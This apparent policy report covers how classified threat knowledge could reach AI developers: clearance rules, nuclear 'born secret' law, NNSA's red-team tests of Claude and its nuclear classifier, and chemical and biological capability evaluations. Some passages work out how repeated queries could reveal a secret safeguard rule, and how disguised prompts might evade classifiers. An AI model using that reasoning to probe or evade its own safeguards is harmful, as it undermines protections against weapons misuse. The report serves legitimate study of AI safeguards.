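Suppose the engineer and his employer now both have clearances, and he has read in an approved room that curling defeats forgers. When he returns to his desk to improve the model, he faces the last-step problem. Anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. A refusal rule that mentions curling sheets is an extract, and a set of training examples built around them probably is too. His uncleared colleagues may not read either one, and he may not save them on the company's ordinary computers.

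The most common security violation among contractors is classified information ending up on unclassified systems, which accounted for 58.9% of their violations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to k4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial summary of DCSA data. Classified information doesn't automatically become declassified when a newspaper prints it, so the engineer would be wise not to confirm such a story to his colleagues.

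The order dates from 2009 and was not written with trained safeguard classifiers in mind. A classifier's weights contain no readable statement of the secret, but what it blocks can still reveal it. A cautious agency would probably treat a classifier trained on secret examples as secret too, in which case the company couldn't run it on its normal servers.

The engineer might act on the secret without giving his reason. This works best for decisions that outsiders could explain in many ways. If he persuades his managers to delay a release by a month, a forger learns almost nothing, because companies delay releases for all sorts of reasons. A new refusal is much easier to interpret. The engineer could hide it among decoys, but he would need many. Suppose forgers would otherwise have 3,000 possible causes of failure to investigate, and he adds 30 new refusals, of which only one matters. A forger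 who discovers all 30 has cut his search by a factor of 100. To limit the cut to a factor of ten, the engineer would need 300 refusals, and 299 of them would annoy papermakers while serving only as decoys. His colleagues also couldn't check his judgment, and if he left the company, they would inherit rules that nobody could explain or safely remove.

Alternatively, the agency could write a sanitised rule and take responsibility for declaring it unclassified. The company could then put the rule into its ordinary code, which makes this the most practical way to refuse dangerous requests immediately and for every user. NNSA has done something similar for nuclear questions. Officials should assume that users will work the rule out, so they should release it only if they would be willing to publish it. Many rules about bottlenecks would fail that test. A rule drawn from three agencies' secrets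 may also need the consent of all three, and each revision would have to go through the agencies again.

The remaining possibility is to run the safeguard on classified systems. The company's ordinary filter would pass suspicious conversations to an approved computer, which would hold the secret rule and return only a verdict. Some filtering services for network traffic already use secret indicators in a similar way. But the verdicts can still reveal the rule. If each question covered half of the remaining causes and the forger saw at once whether the model refused, 12 answers would be enough to find one cause among 3,000, because 2^12 is 4,096. Real questions don't divide the causes so evenly, but hundreds of them from one account would make up for this.

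The company can reduce the leak by flagging conversations silently and delaying its response. A cleared reviewer might examine a flagged conversation the next day and close the account a week later, along with others that the company was closing anyway. This could catch dangerous users who come back repeatedly, but it would not stop the first dangerous answer. Customers might also object to their conversations being copied to a government-approved system, especially if most of those conversations turn out to be innocent.

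### Non-citizens and allied governments

AI companies recruit worldwide, but the clearance system largely excludes non-US citizens. Hersman considers it neither realistic nor appropriate to share sensitive information widely inside frontier developers, particularly where non-citizens work. Executive Order 12968, one of the orders underlying the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, makes a narrow exception. It allows an agency to give a foreign employee with special expertise limited access for a specific project, up to the level that the United States would release to the employee's own government.

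The Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exchange a great deal of intelligence. Under Executive Order 13526, a US agency may give a foreign government classified information that originated in another agency if that agency consents, or if a law, a directive or the President permits it. The order sets no general limit on what close allies may receive, so what can be shared largely depends on the originating agency and how it has marked the document. Nuclear weapons information again follows separate rules.

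Because this exchange runs between governments, a British citizen at an American developer is a hard case. She might lead the team in California that builds the company's safeguard classifiers. Her government may already have the secret, and may have cleared her for a previous job in London. Neither fact allows a US official to tell her, because the United States released the secret to the British government and she now works for a private American company. The agency could seek limited access for her, which it might justify by her expertise. Otherwise the company has to brief one of her American subordinates, who then can't tell her why he wants the classifier changed.

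British officials could brief her themselves if the US originator agreed, perhaps through the UK's AI Security Institute. She would then have the same last-step problem as the engineer, and would also need permission to discuss the secret with her cleared American colleagues. To hold a US facility clearance, a company must exist under American law and be located in the United States, so Google DeepMind's British company could not hold one even if its American parent did.

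Classified information from allies can occasionally be easier to share than the US government's own. US agencies normally have to protect it at least as well as the government that supplied it does. But if that government asks for less protection than the United States gives its own Confidential documents, a US agency may show the information to people who need it, even if they have no clearance and have not signed a non-disclosure agreement. A British warning with a low classification could therefore reach a developer's whole safety team, although a classified American report on the same threat could not.

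Hersman would connect existing bodies, such as CAISI and the UK institute, and bring in other Five Eyes partners later. She thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate, and that export controls would complicate even the looser network. She also warns that profound gaps in knowledge separate the US and UK from most other countries, and expects the gaps to widen because foreigners have little access to the most advanced models.

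### Cleared staff and former intelligence officers

There is no public count of cleared employees at AI companies. Federal rules in the eCFR bar a company from using its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, though its job advertisements may say that a position requires a personal clearance. Hiring from government is easier to track. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of November 2026 that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who served twice as deputy director of the CIA.

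Most of this hiring is a defence against spies. Anthropic told investors that it expects people to keep applying for its jobs under false identities, and a former intelligence officer is well qualified to catch them. The hiring is weak evidence that the companies receive classified information about misuse. Officials who leave an agency are not allowed to take classified information with them, and their past work doesn't give them a need to know about current threats. They do know which office to ask and what a useful answer would look like. Those with a current clearance may also be able to return to classified work quickly, since the Performance Accountability Council says that transferring an already vetted person within the Pentagon takes about two days. Agencies may also help companies vet their staff under the security partnerships in NSPM-11.

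Clearance to supply models for classified networks does not give a company permission to receive threat information. Suppose a developer installs a model on a secret military network. Its technicians receive clearances because they need to know how the network works. Officers may type secrets into the model, but those secrets stay on the network, and the technicians have no general right to read them. The staff who decide what the public version refuses may have no clearances. To brief them on a foreign weapons programme, an agency would have to establish a separate need to know.

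A developer could also lose most of its government business and still be worth briefing, because NSPM-11 accepts the sharing of threat intelligence as a reason to spare a contract for up to a year.

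## Nuclear and radiological weapons

Many of the rules above do not apply to nuclear weapons information, which Congress put under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. Under that law, a fact can be secret even if no official has ever seen it, so an AI developer could produce secret information unintentionally by asking its own model certain questions. In 2024 and 2025, NNSA and Anthropic also made the best-documented attempt to turn an agency's secret knowledge into a working safeguard, in this case against nuclear weapons risks.

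### Restricted Data

Restricted Data is secret from the start, whereas most other information becomes classified only when an official decides that a leak would do damage. Congress defined Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has since released. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that any fact fitting this definition is secret, whether a government laboratory, a private company or a Princeton undergraduate discovers it, which is why lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret".

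| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it secret | An official's decision | The definition in the Act |
| Whose information it can be | Only what the government owns, produces or controls | Anyone's |
| How it becomes public | On a date set in advance, or by an official's decision | Only when the government removes it from the category |

Restricted Data is a category of information, not a fourth level of secrecy, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. The Energy Department keeps a list of the information removed from the category since 1946. An AI developer can treat the facts on that list as safe for a model to discuss, but can't infer much about facts that aren't on it.

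When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, many leading academic scientists had just worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, this made peacetime controls on their subject seem less strange to them than they would have before the war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry, which meant giving private companies access to some Restricted Data. Federal regulations still allow this access (eCFR, *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*). An AI developer could cite the arrangement as a precedent, but unlike a reactor company, it would need the data to make its product refuse requests rather than to make it work.

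### The Progressive case

In 1979 the writer Howard Morland used public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees to write an article for The Progressive, an American magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction, which banned publication while the case continued.

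The government dropped the case as moot before a final judgment because other people had published similar material. The Supreme Court lost what may have been its best chance to decide whether the "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment.

Nobody knows whether the Constitution lets the government silence a person who has worked out a nuclear secret from public sources. The one order suggesting that it does came from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts. The order also left the role of intent unclear. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Zhang and Henderson think the judge took the second condition almost for granted once the government had shown that the article could do harm.

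### A model that works out a secret

Suppose a user asks a model a long series of physics questions, and the model combines facts from a hundred published papers into a correct account of something the government still keeps secret. In this case, nobody leaked anything, and the model never processed a classified document.

Zhang and Henderson think the model's answer may well be Restricted Data, because the model has done what Morland did. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. They write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

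Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can download a model and retrieve nuclear secrets from it, the weights themselves, or the part of them that encodes the secret, may have been Restricted Data since training. If users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can filter its output, and perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data. A developer that published its weights couldn't use that defence or recall the copies.

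Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that a developer would be liable even for an answer assembled from public sources. That seems too confident, because their argument depends on a temporary order that no higher court reviewed. Morland also knew exactly what he had written, unlike a company that serves millions of conversations. A court might decide that a developer can't have "reason to believe" anything about an answer that none of its staff has read. No court has ruled on whether a model's output or its weights can be Restricted Data.

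If Zhang and Henderson are right about intent, the law also discourages companies from being candid about risks. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were getting closer to posing real CBRN risks. Zhang and Henderson point out that a prosecutor could use such a statement to show that the company had reason to expect harm. A company that kept quiet would leave less evidence, so a cautious legal department has a reason to tone down the warnings that officials most need to hear.

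The Act may also restrict state governments. Zhang and Henderson argue that it could override state laws on nuclear information, including parts of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for some mass-casualty harms. The governor vetoed the bill. If they are right, federal law might prevent a state that wanted to regulate all four CBRN risks together from regulating nuclear information.

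### Whether a company may test for it

Anthropic describes evaluating nuclear risks as "challenging for a private company acting alone". Suppose a tester at an AI company asks a model three times how some part of a weapon works and gets three different answers. Without access to nuclear secrets, he can't tell which is right, if any. He could send all three to NNSA, but if an official replies that the second answer is a serious problem, she has told him which one is right. She could reply only that the model "has a problem", which reveals less but also tells him less about what to fix.

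If one of the answers is right, the company may also have Restricted Data in an ordinary log file that dozens of uncleared engineers can open and that its computers back up every night.

It is unclear whether the tester has broken the law. These criminal provisions focus on harm to the United States, and he is trying to prevent harm, so a prosecution seems unlikely. But the government can intervene without prosecuting. Zhang and Henderson note that the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" violate the Act, and that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. They want the government to publish thresholds at which a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, with guidance on how to test for them. They say private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies, but smaller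 developers will need a clear procedure as their models improve.

In the meantime, the safest course for a company is to let NNSA question the model on a government system. The graders then already know the secrets, and any that appear in the model's answers are already on a system approved to hold them.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

Anthropic began a pilot with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA's experts began by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and NNSA was also to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

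The work began six months before Biden signed NSM-25, so his instructions to NNSA extended what the agency had already started with at least one company. Wendin Smith, an NNSA associate administrator, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could do their own testing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude 3 Sonnet revealed something serious, revealed nothing, or gave answers that sounded alarming but were wrong. Withholding the findings would be reasonable in any of these cases, since an adversary could use a published list of a model's nuclear failures to work out where to look.

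A clean result from such a test would not prove that a safeguard works. Anthropic had no nuclear secrets to train Claude on, so a model that revealed none may have had none to reveal. But Morland's article shows that public facts can add up to something the government considers secret, and a model trained on far more text than he had read might make more such connections. The testers could also learn from a weak model. After a year of questioning Claude, they could recognise a worrying conversation with it, and they used that knowledge in the next stage.

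### From a list of indicators to a safeguard classifier

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear safeguard classifier with NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. Most public information about the classifier comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success.

NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's team. This could mean that the list was unclassified, or that only cleared employees read it. The list was probably unclassified or close to it, because Anthropic built it into a program that runs on its customers' conversations, and NNSA is unlikely to have allowed that if it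 considered the contents secret. In effect, NNSA wrote a tear line, which avoided the last-step problem, in which an engineer learns a secret but can't put it into the product.

Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a safeguard classifier. To test it, they needed examples of dangerous and harmless conversations, but neither side could supply real ones because NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. NNSA instead provided example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. The two sides then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

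The solution is clever because nobody had to hand over what they most wanted to protect. An official can confirm, without saying why, that a program was right to mark a prompt "harmful". Each confirmation reveals a little, and over hundreds of prompts a careful engineer could start to guess the reasons, but NNSA chose the examples and could leave out any that would reveal too much.

### The test results

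In preliminary testing, the safeguard classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The overall figure is the least informative of the three because it depends on how many harmful prompts the testers included, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and other coverage rounded it to 96% and led with it.

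Anthropic's page gives no breakdown, but the three figures imply one. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, because there were no false alarms. The program missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of the whole test. Harmful prompts were therefore about 73% of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the test had exactly 300 prompts, the results were roughly these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
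|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, even though none of them triggered a false alarm. If the true rate were 3.6%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 81 harmless prompts would be 0.964^81, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero up to about 3.6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. When nearly all conversations are harmless, even a rate of 0.1% can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

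The detection rate is better supported. With about 219 harmful prompts, the same standard gives a range of roughly 91% to 97%. Both ranges assume that the artificial prompts resemble real conversations, which Anthropic found to be only partly true.

### Live conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the safeguard classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It reported that the classifier worked well on this traffic, but real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the artificial ones.

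The program raised some false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which has more context because it reviews several flagged conversations together. The company concluded that combining tools is more precise than using any one alone. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish how many conversations the program flagged or how many of the flags were wrong, so outsiders cannot calculate the false-alarm rate in live use.

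Anthropic's one example of a correct alarm is also limited. The new program flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some Anthropic employees who were testing Claude and didn't know the program was running. This was a fair surprise test and better evidence than the artificial prompts, but the employees weren't trying to get past this particular safeguard or build a weapon. Anthropic gives no example of the program catching an outside user trying to misuse Claude. There may have been none to catch, since Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare.

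Someone at Anthropic also had to decide that the flagged conversations were harmless. That's easy when a user is asking about the news. It would be much harder with a technical conversation containing an indicator if NNSA had not told the reviewer why that indicator mattered.

### What the figures leave out

NNSA supplied both the indicators and the example prompts, so the artificial test mostly measured whether the program had learned NNSA's indicators. It could not show whether people in a real weapons programme ask questions that NNSA hadn't thought of. The 94.8% result therefore doesn't measure whether the list of indicators is right, although NNSA's experience makes its list far more likely to be right than an outsider's would be.

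The published results also don't include a separate figure for users who disguise their purpose. A careful adversary could spread questions over many accounts, present them as coursework, or ask only about the one step their own scientists can't solve. Zhang and Henderson call safeguards added after training "fairly porous". A program that catches 95% of plainly worded prompts might catch far fewer disguised ones. It would still have some value, because people who don't disguise their purpose are probably less skilled and may be the ones a model would help most.

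The most important omission for the subject of classified sharing is that Anthropic published no comparison with a classifier built without secret knowledge. Suppose nuclear physicists with no access to secrets had written their own list of indicators from textbooks and published history, and Anthropic had built a second safeguard classifier from it. If both classifiers caught about 95% of a fresh set of prompts that NNSA had kept back, the secret knowledge behind NNSA's list would have added little that a test could detect. If the second classifier caught 60%, the case for sharing would be strong. The comparison would need a larger set of prompts, because a difference of one percentage point among 219 harmful prompts is only about two prompts.

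NNSA's help was probably useful even if its list contained no surprises. The agency could tell Anthropic which labels were wrong, and few outsiders have the knowledge to do that. It could also test the model without the legal problem that Anthropic would have faced by testing alone.

The program's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is much harder to estimate. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no model can supply. Phillips drew that lesson from his own design and argued for stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson ask whether restricting information is still the right approach if anyone with access to a good model can reconstruct the secrets, and suggest paying more attention to later stages. But a state program that already has the material might still gain from a model that finds the mistake in a failed design, so focusing on later stages doesn't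 rule out restricting information.

The figures also date from August 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks. Zhang and Henderson single out systems that can do their own research and use tools to reconstruct nuclear secrets. Such a system might do most of the dangerous work in code and files, where a program trained on short artificial prompts may not detect it.

### Other developers

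Anthropic said that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a working group on nuclear risks that draws on member companies and outside experts in nuclear security. Because of the information hazard, the Forum publishes the group's material only after specialists have reviewed it. Neither the Forum's page nor Anthropic's identifies a company that has adopted the method. Besides a description of Anthropic's work, another developer would need NNSA's list or one like it, and officials with the time to check the developer's results.

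NNSA's plans for testing always extended beyond one company. Its budget request for fiscal year 2025, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN)*, covered tests of both open-source and industry AI systems. The request for fiscal year 2027, in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, includes money to keep experts who can evaluate what frontier models know about nuclear and radiological weapons "at appropriate classification levels". This is good evidence that the government means to continue such tests, even though Trump's public AI documents of June 2026 contain no instruction to carry them out. NNSA requested $152 million more for counterterrorism and counterproliferation than in 2026. The request gives no separate figure for AI, and the increase also has to pay for emergency equipment, training, nuclear forensics and a new operations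 centre.

One item in the request concerns the problem that Morland raised. The department wants to study whether AI tools, combined with openly available computer codes, undermine its current information security standards. For decades, officials have released facts and software assuming that few people could put them together. If a model can now do this easily, some of those releases may look unwise, but the government can't take them back.

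NNSA has been short of equipment for testing AI models. Biden gave it until February 2025 to seek the ability to test them rapidly. Yet TMF's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, which describes a federal technology grant that started in December 2025, reports that limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The agency is to receive $28.4 million, which it has to divide among AI testing, wildfire tracking and software for radiological emergencies. With such limited capacity for testing, NNSA would have difficulty doing for five companies what it did for Anthropic.

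Computing power for secret nuclear work has since grown. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that may process information up to Secret/Restricted Data across its sites. Its first announced use is the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. Such a system could in principle also host tests of commercial models or train a safeguard classifier on secret examples, but the agency would still have to decide whether it could release the trained classifier.

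Most of the national laboratories' other work with AI companies involves using the models. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes how Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado for national security research. CSIS worries that hackers who break into a shared research system to steal a company's model might also pick up clues about nuclear work, and that the government could mistake commercial spying for an attack on its nuclear systems. It recommends that the government designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they receive more threat intelligence, which would mainly help them protect their models. A laboratory that runs a company's model for its own physicists learns what the model can do, but secrecy rules may well prevent it from passing those lessons to the people who decide what the public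 version refuses.

Allied governments could take part in testing AI models for nuclear risks only within narrow limits, because the Atomic Energy Act forbids exchanges of Restricted Data with other countries except as it specifically authorises. The NNSA office that studies how AI changes the nuclear threat holds classified technical exchanges with Britain and France under mutual defence agreements, according to the Department of Energy's budget request. The request doesn't mention AI models as a subject of those exchanges.

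### Radiological devices

Much less of the knowledge relevant to radiological devices, or "dirty bombs", is secret. Restricted Data concerns atomic weapons and special nuclear material, and many radioactive sources, such as the caesium in some hospital equipment, are neither. Officials can still classify particular facts under the ordinary rules, but a company can use public expertise to write most of its test questions with little risk of creating Restricted Data. The hardest step for an attacker is getting the material, so the government concentrates on removing it. NNSA told Congress that it has replaced, or is replacing, almost 90% of the caesium-based blood irradiators in the United States with devices that have no radioactive source. An AI developer would therefore gain more from a warning that a particular group is trying to buy or steal a source than from technical secrets about dirty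 bombs. With such a warning, its reviewers would know which suspicious accounts to examine first.

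## Chemical and biological weapons

Little of the science behind chemical and biological weapons is secret, which makes them more like dirty bombs than nuclear weapons. Doctors, farmers and drug makers need most of it, so it is published in journals and textbooks. No law makes it classified from the moment it is created. If a microbiologist works out something dangerous from published papers, her finding isn't classified, because the government doesn't control her work. The 2009 executive order on classified information also forbids the government to classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security.

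An AI company can test its models on biology with much less legal risk than on bomb design. It can hire virologists to write test questions, and it can publish the scores. It will have much more trouble learning who has tried to build chemical or biological weapons, how they failed and which attacks the defences would miss.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying science | Partly secret | Mostly published |
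| What makes a fact secret | The definition in the Atomic Energy Act | An official's decision |
| What agencies know that developers don't | How the weapons work, and who wants them | Who has tried, how they failed and what defences miss |
| Agency with most of the expertise | NNSA | None |

### The record of failures

Some attempts to make chemical and biological weapons are publicly documented. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried for years to make biological weapons and failed, then killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members stood trial, and researchers later interviewed some of them, so anyone can read about where a rich group with trained scientists went wrong. There is no public record like this for an attempt that an intelligence service stopped early or is still watching.

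For an AI developer, a failed attempt to make a chemical or biological weapon can be more informative than a successful one, because it shows where a model's help would have made a difference. But the people in these cases worked without AI, and a good model may remove the obstacle that stopped them and leave a different one, so an agency that knows the history would still need to see what the model can do.

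Intelligence agencies have also misjudged foreign weapons programmes. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed, and Western governments learned its true size only after scientists defected. In 2002 US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake when they judged that Iraq had biological weapons, and inspectors found none after the invasion. Before basing a safeguard on a secret assessment of a foreign programme, a developer should ask how confident the agency is in it.

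### Too weak and too strict at once

Suppose a developer's biologists read the published literature and list 40 topics that the model should refuse to discuss. An official who has followed real attempts could tell them that only six topics matter, and that the list includes four of them. Without that information, the model would refuse 36 topics for little benefit, which would annoy students and vaccine researchers, and would still answer questions on two topics that would help an attacker. If the biologists made the list longer, they would add the missing two only by luck.

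Developers respond to this uncertainty by blocking many requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable, the public version, blocks much biology research that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Mythos has looser safeguards, and biologists can apply for access through a verification programme. Blocking broadly is sensible when a developer doesn't know which requests are dangerous, but without threat information the developer can't tell whether it is blocking too much or too little.

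Some weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards are not caused by a lack of intelligence from governments. Anthropic disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026 it did not run its biological safeguard classifiers on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could have run the classifiers without any classified information. Intelligence could have helped with vetting the contractors, since many of the outside firms responsible for it couldn't have screened out a dangerous applicant.

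### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each use two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI sets out its thresholds, High and Critical, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significantly help them to make or obtain a known type of weapon, and use it, with potentially catastrophic results |
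| High (OpenAI) | Novices | Give meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team | Replace the rare specialists it would need to develop a novel weapon |
| Critical (OpenAI) | An expert, or no one | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person |

A company can learn something about CB-1 and High by recruiting students and watching them work. To assess CB-2, it needs an estimate of what a foreign weapons programme can already do without AI, because it can't run the same kind of test on such a programme. Intelligence agencies are in the best position to make that estimate.

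Anthropic makes an estimate of this sort in its definition of CB-2, which describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to novel chemical and biological weapons. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what limits secret programmes. One programme might have all the specialists it needs but be unable to produce enough material. A model well short of CB-2 could help that programme by solving the production problem, while a model past CB-2 might add almost nothing.

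Anthropic has since reworded the definition. An earlier version concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is easier to test because a company can ask leading specialists to compare the model with themselves. But such a test would assume, rather than establish, what real teams lack.

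Whether a developer should worry more about a state programme or small groups depends on how many groups there are, how much its model helps each actor, and how many people their weapons would kill. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model raises one state programme's chance of success from 60% to 66%, and raises the chance for each of 20 small groups from 1% to 3%. On average it adds 0.06 successes by the state and 0.4 by the groups (20 × 0.02), so the developer should worry more about the groups. If there are only two groups, they add 0.04, and the state matters more. If the state's weapon would kill ten times as many people as a group's, the state matters more even with 20 groups. The developer can't measure any of these inputs by testing its model, but a government agency can at least narrow them down.

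### Where current models stand

The two September 2026 system cards put the leading models between the lower and upper thresholds. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and judges it to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so crossing the lower threshold no longer distinguishes new models from one another.

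Both companies describe the lower classification as a precaution. OpenAI found that Astra exceeded its cut-offs on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, and says that further studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion. On a 60-question test of practical know-how, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' consensus score of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Counting refusals as wrong can understate the knowledge of a model trained to be careful, while counting them all as correct can overstate it.

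To test for the Critical threshold, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra fell short of the cut-off on all four tests. On one, which asked how small changes affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI says such cut-offs are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the four.

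Those experts can judge what would impress a biologist, but it is much harder for them to say whether a score of 0.60 indicates enough help to overcome the actual difficulty in a particular weapons programme. Some of the 14 may have worked on secret programmes, but they can't lawfully include what they learned there in a survey answer. An agency could test the cut-off against its own files and tell OpenAI only whether it was too high or too low.

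Anthropic relied more on people's opinions of the model. It asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a rating of 3, and a third gave it 0.

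There were so few chemists, and they disagreed so much, that the chemical rating is close to a guess. An official who knew how real chemical weapons programmes solved the same problems could say which chemist was right, perhaps without explaining why. OpenAI has even less direct evidence on chemistry because it concentrates on biology, where it thinks the potential harm is greater. It uses the biological results to classify models in both areas.

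Anthropic also ran an exercise closer to the CB-2 question. It paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

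This suggests that a model can make up for much of a team's missing expertise, at least on paper. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten, and others were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. The same model may therefore be dangerous when used by a group with one good scientist and nearly useless to a group without one, and an intelligence agency may know which groups have such a scientist.

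### The virology test

Models from 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. Test takers get credit for a question only if they choose every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

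Current models score far above that average. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, and SecureBio measured almost the same score for Astra after excluding the questions Astra refused. The test also no longer separates the best models from each other. Claude Opus 5 was three points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's older version of the test software, but four points behind on the updated version.

In 2025 the result was a useful warning because it showed that models had knowledge many people had assumed only experienced virologists would have. It provides little evidence about what happens when a person tries to use that knowledge in a laboratory, and even less about a state programme, which already employs virologists.

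### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with real laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safeguard classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used harmless materials to work through tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI.

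Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The difference is one person, so the trial gives no evidence that models helped beginners finish.

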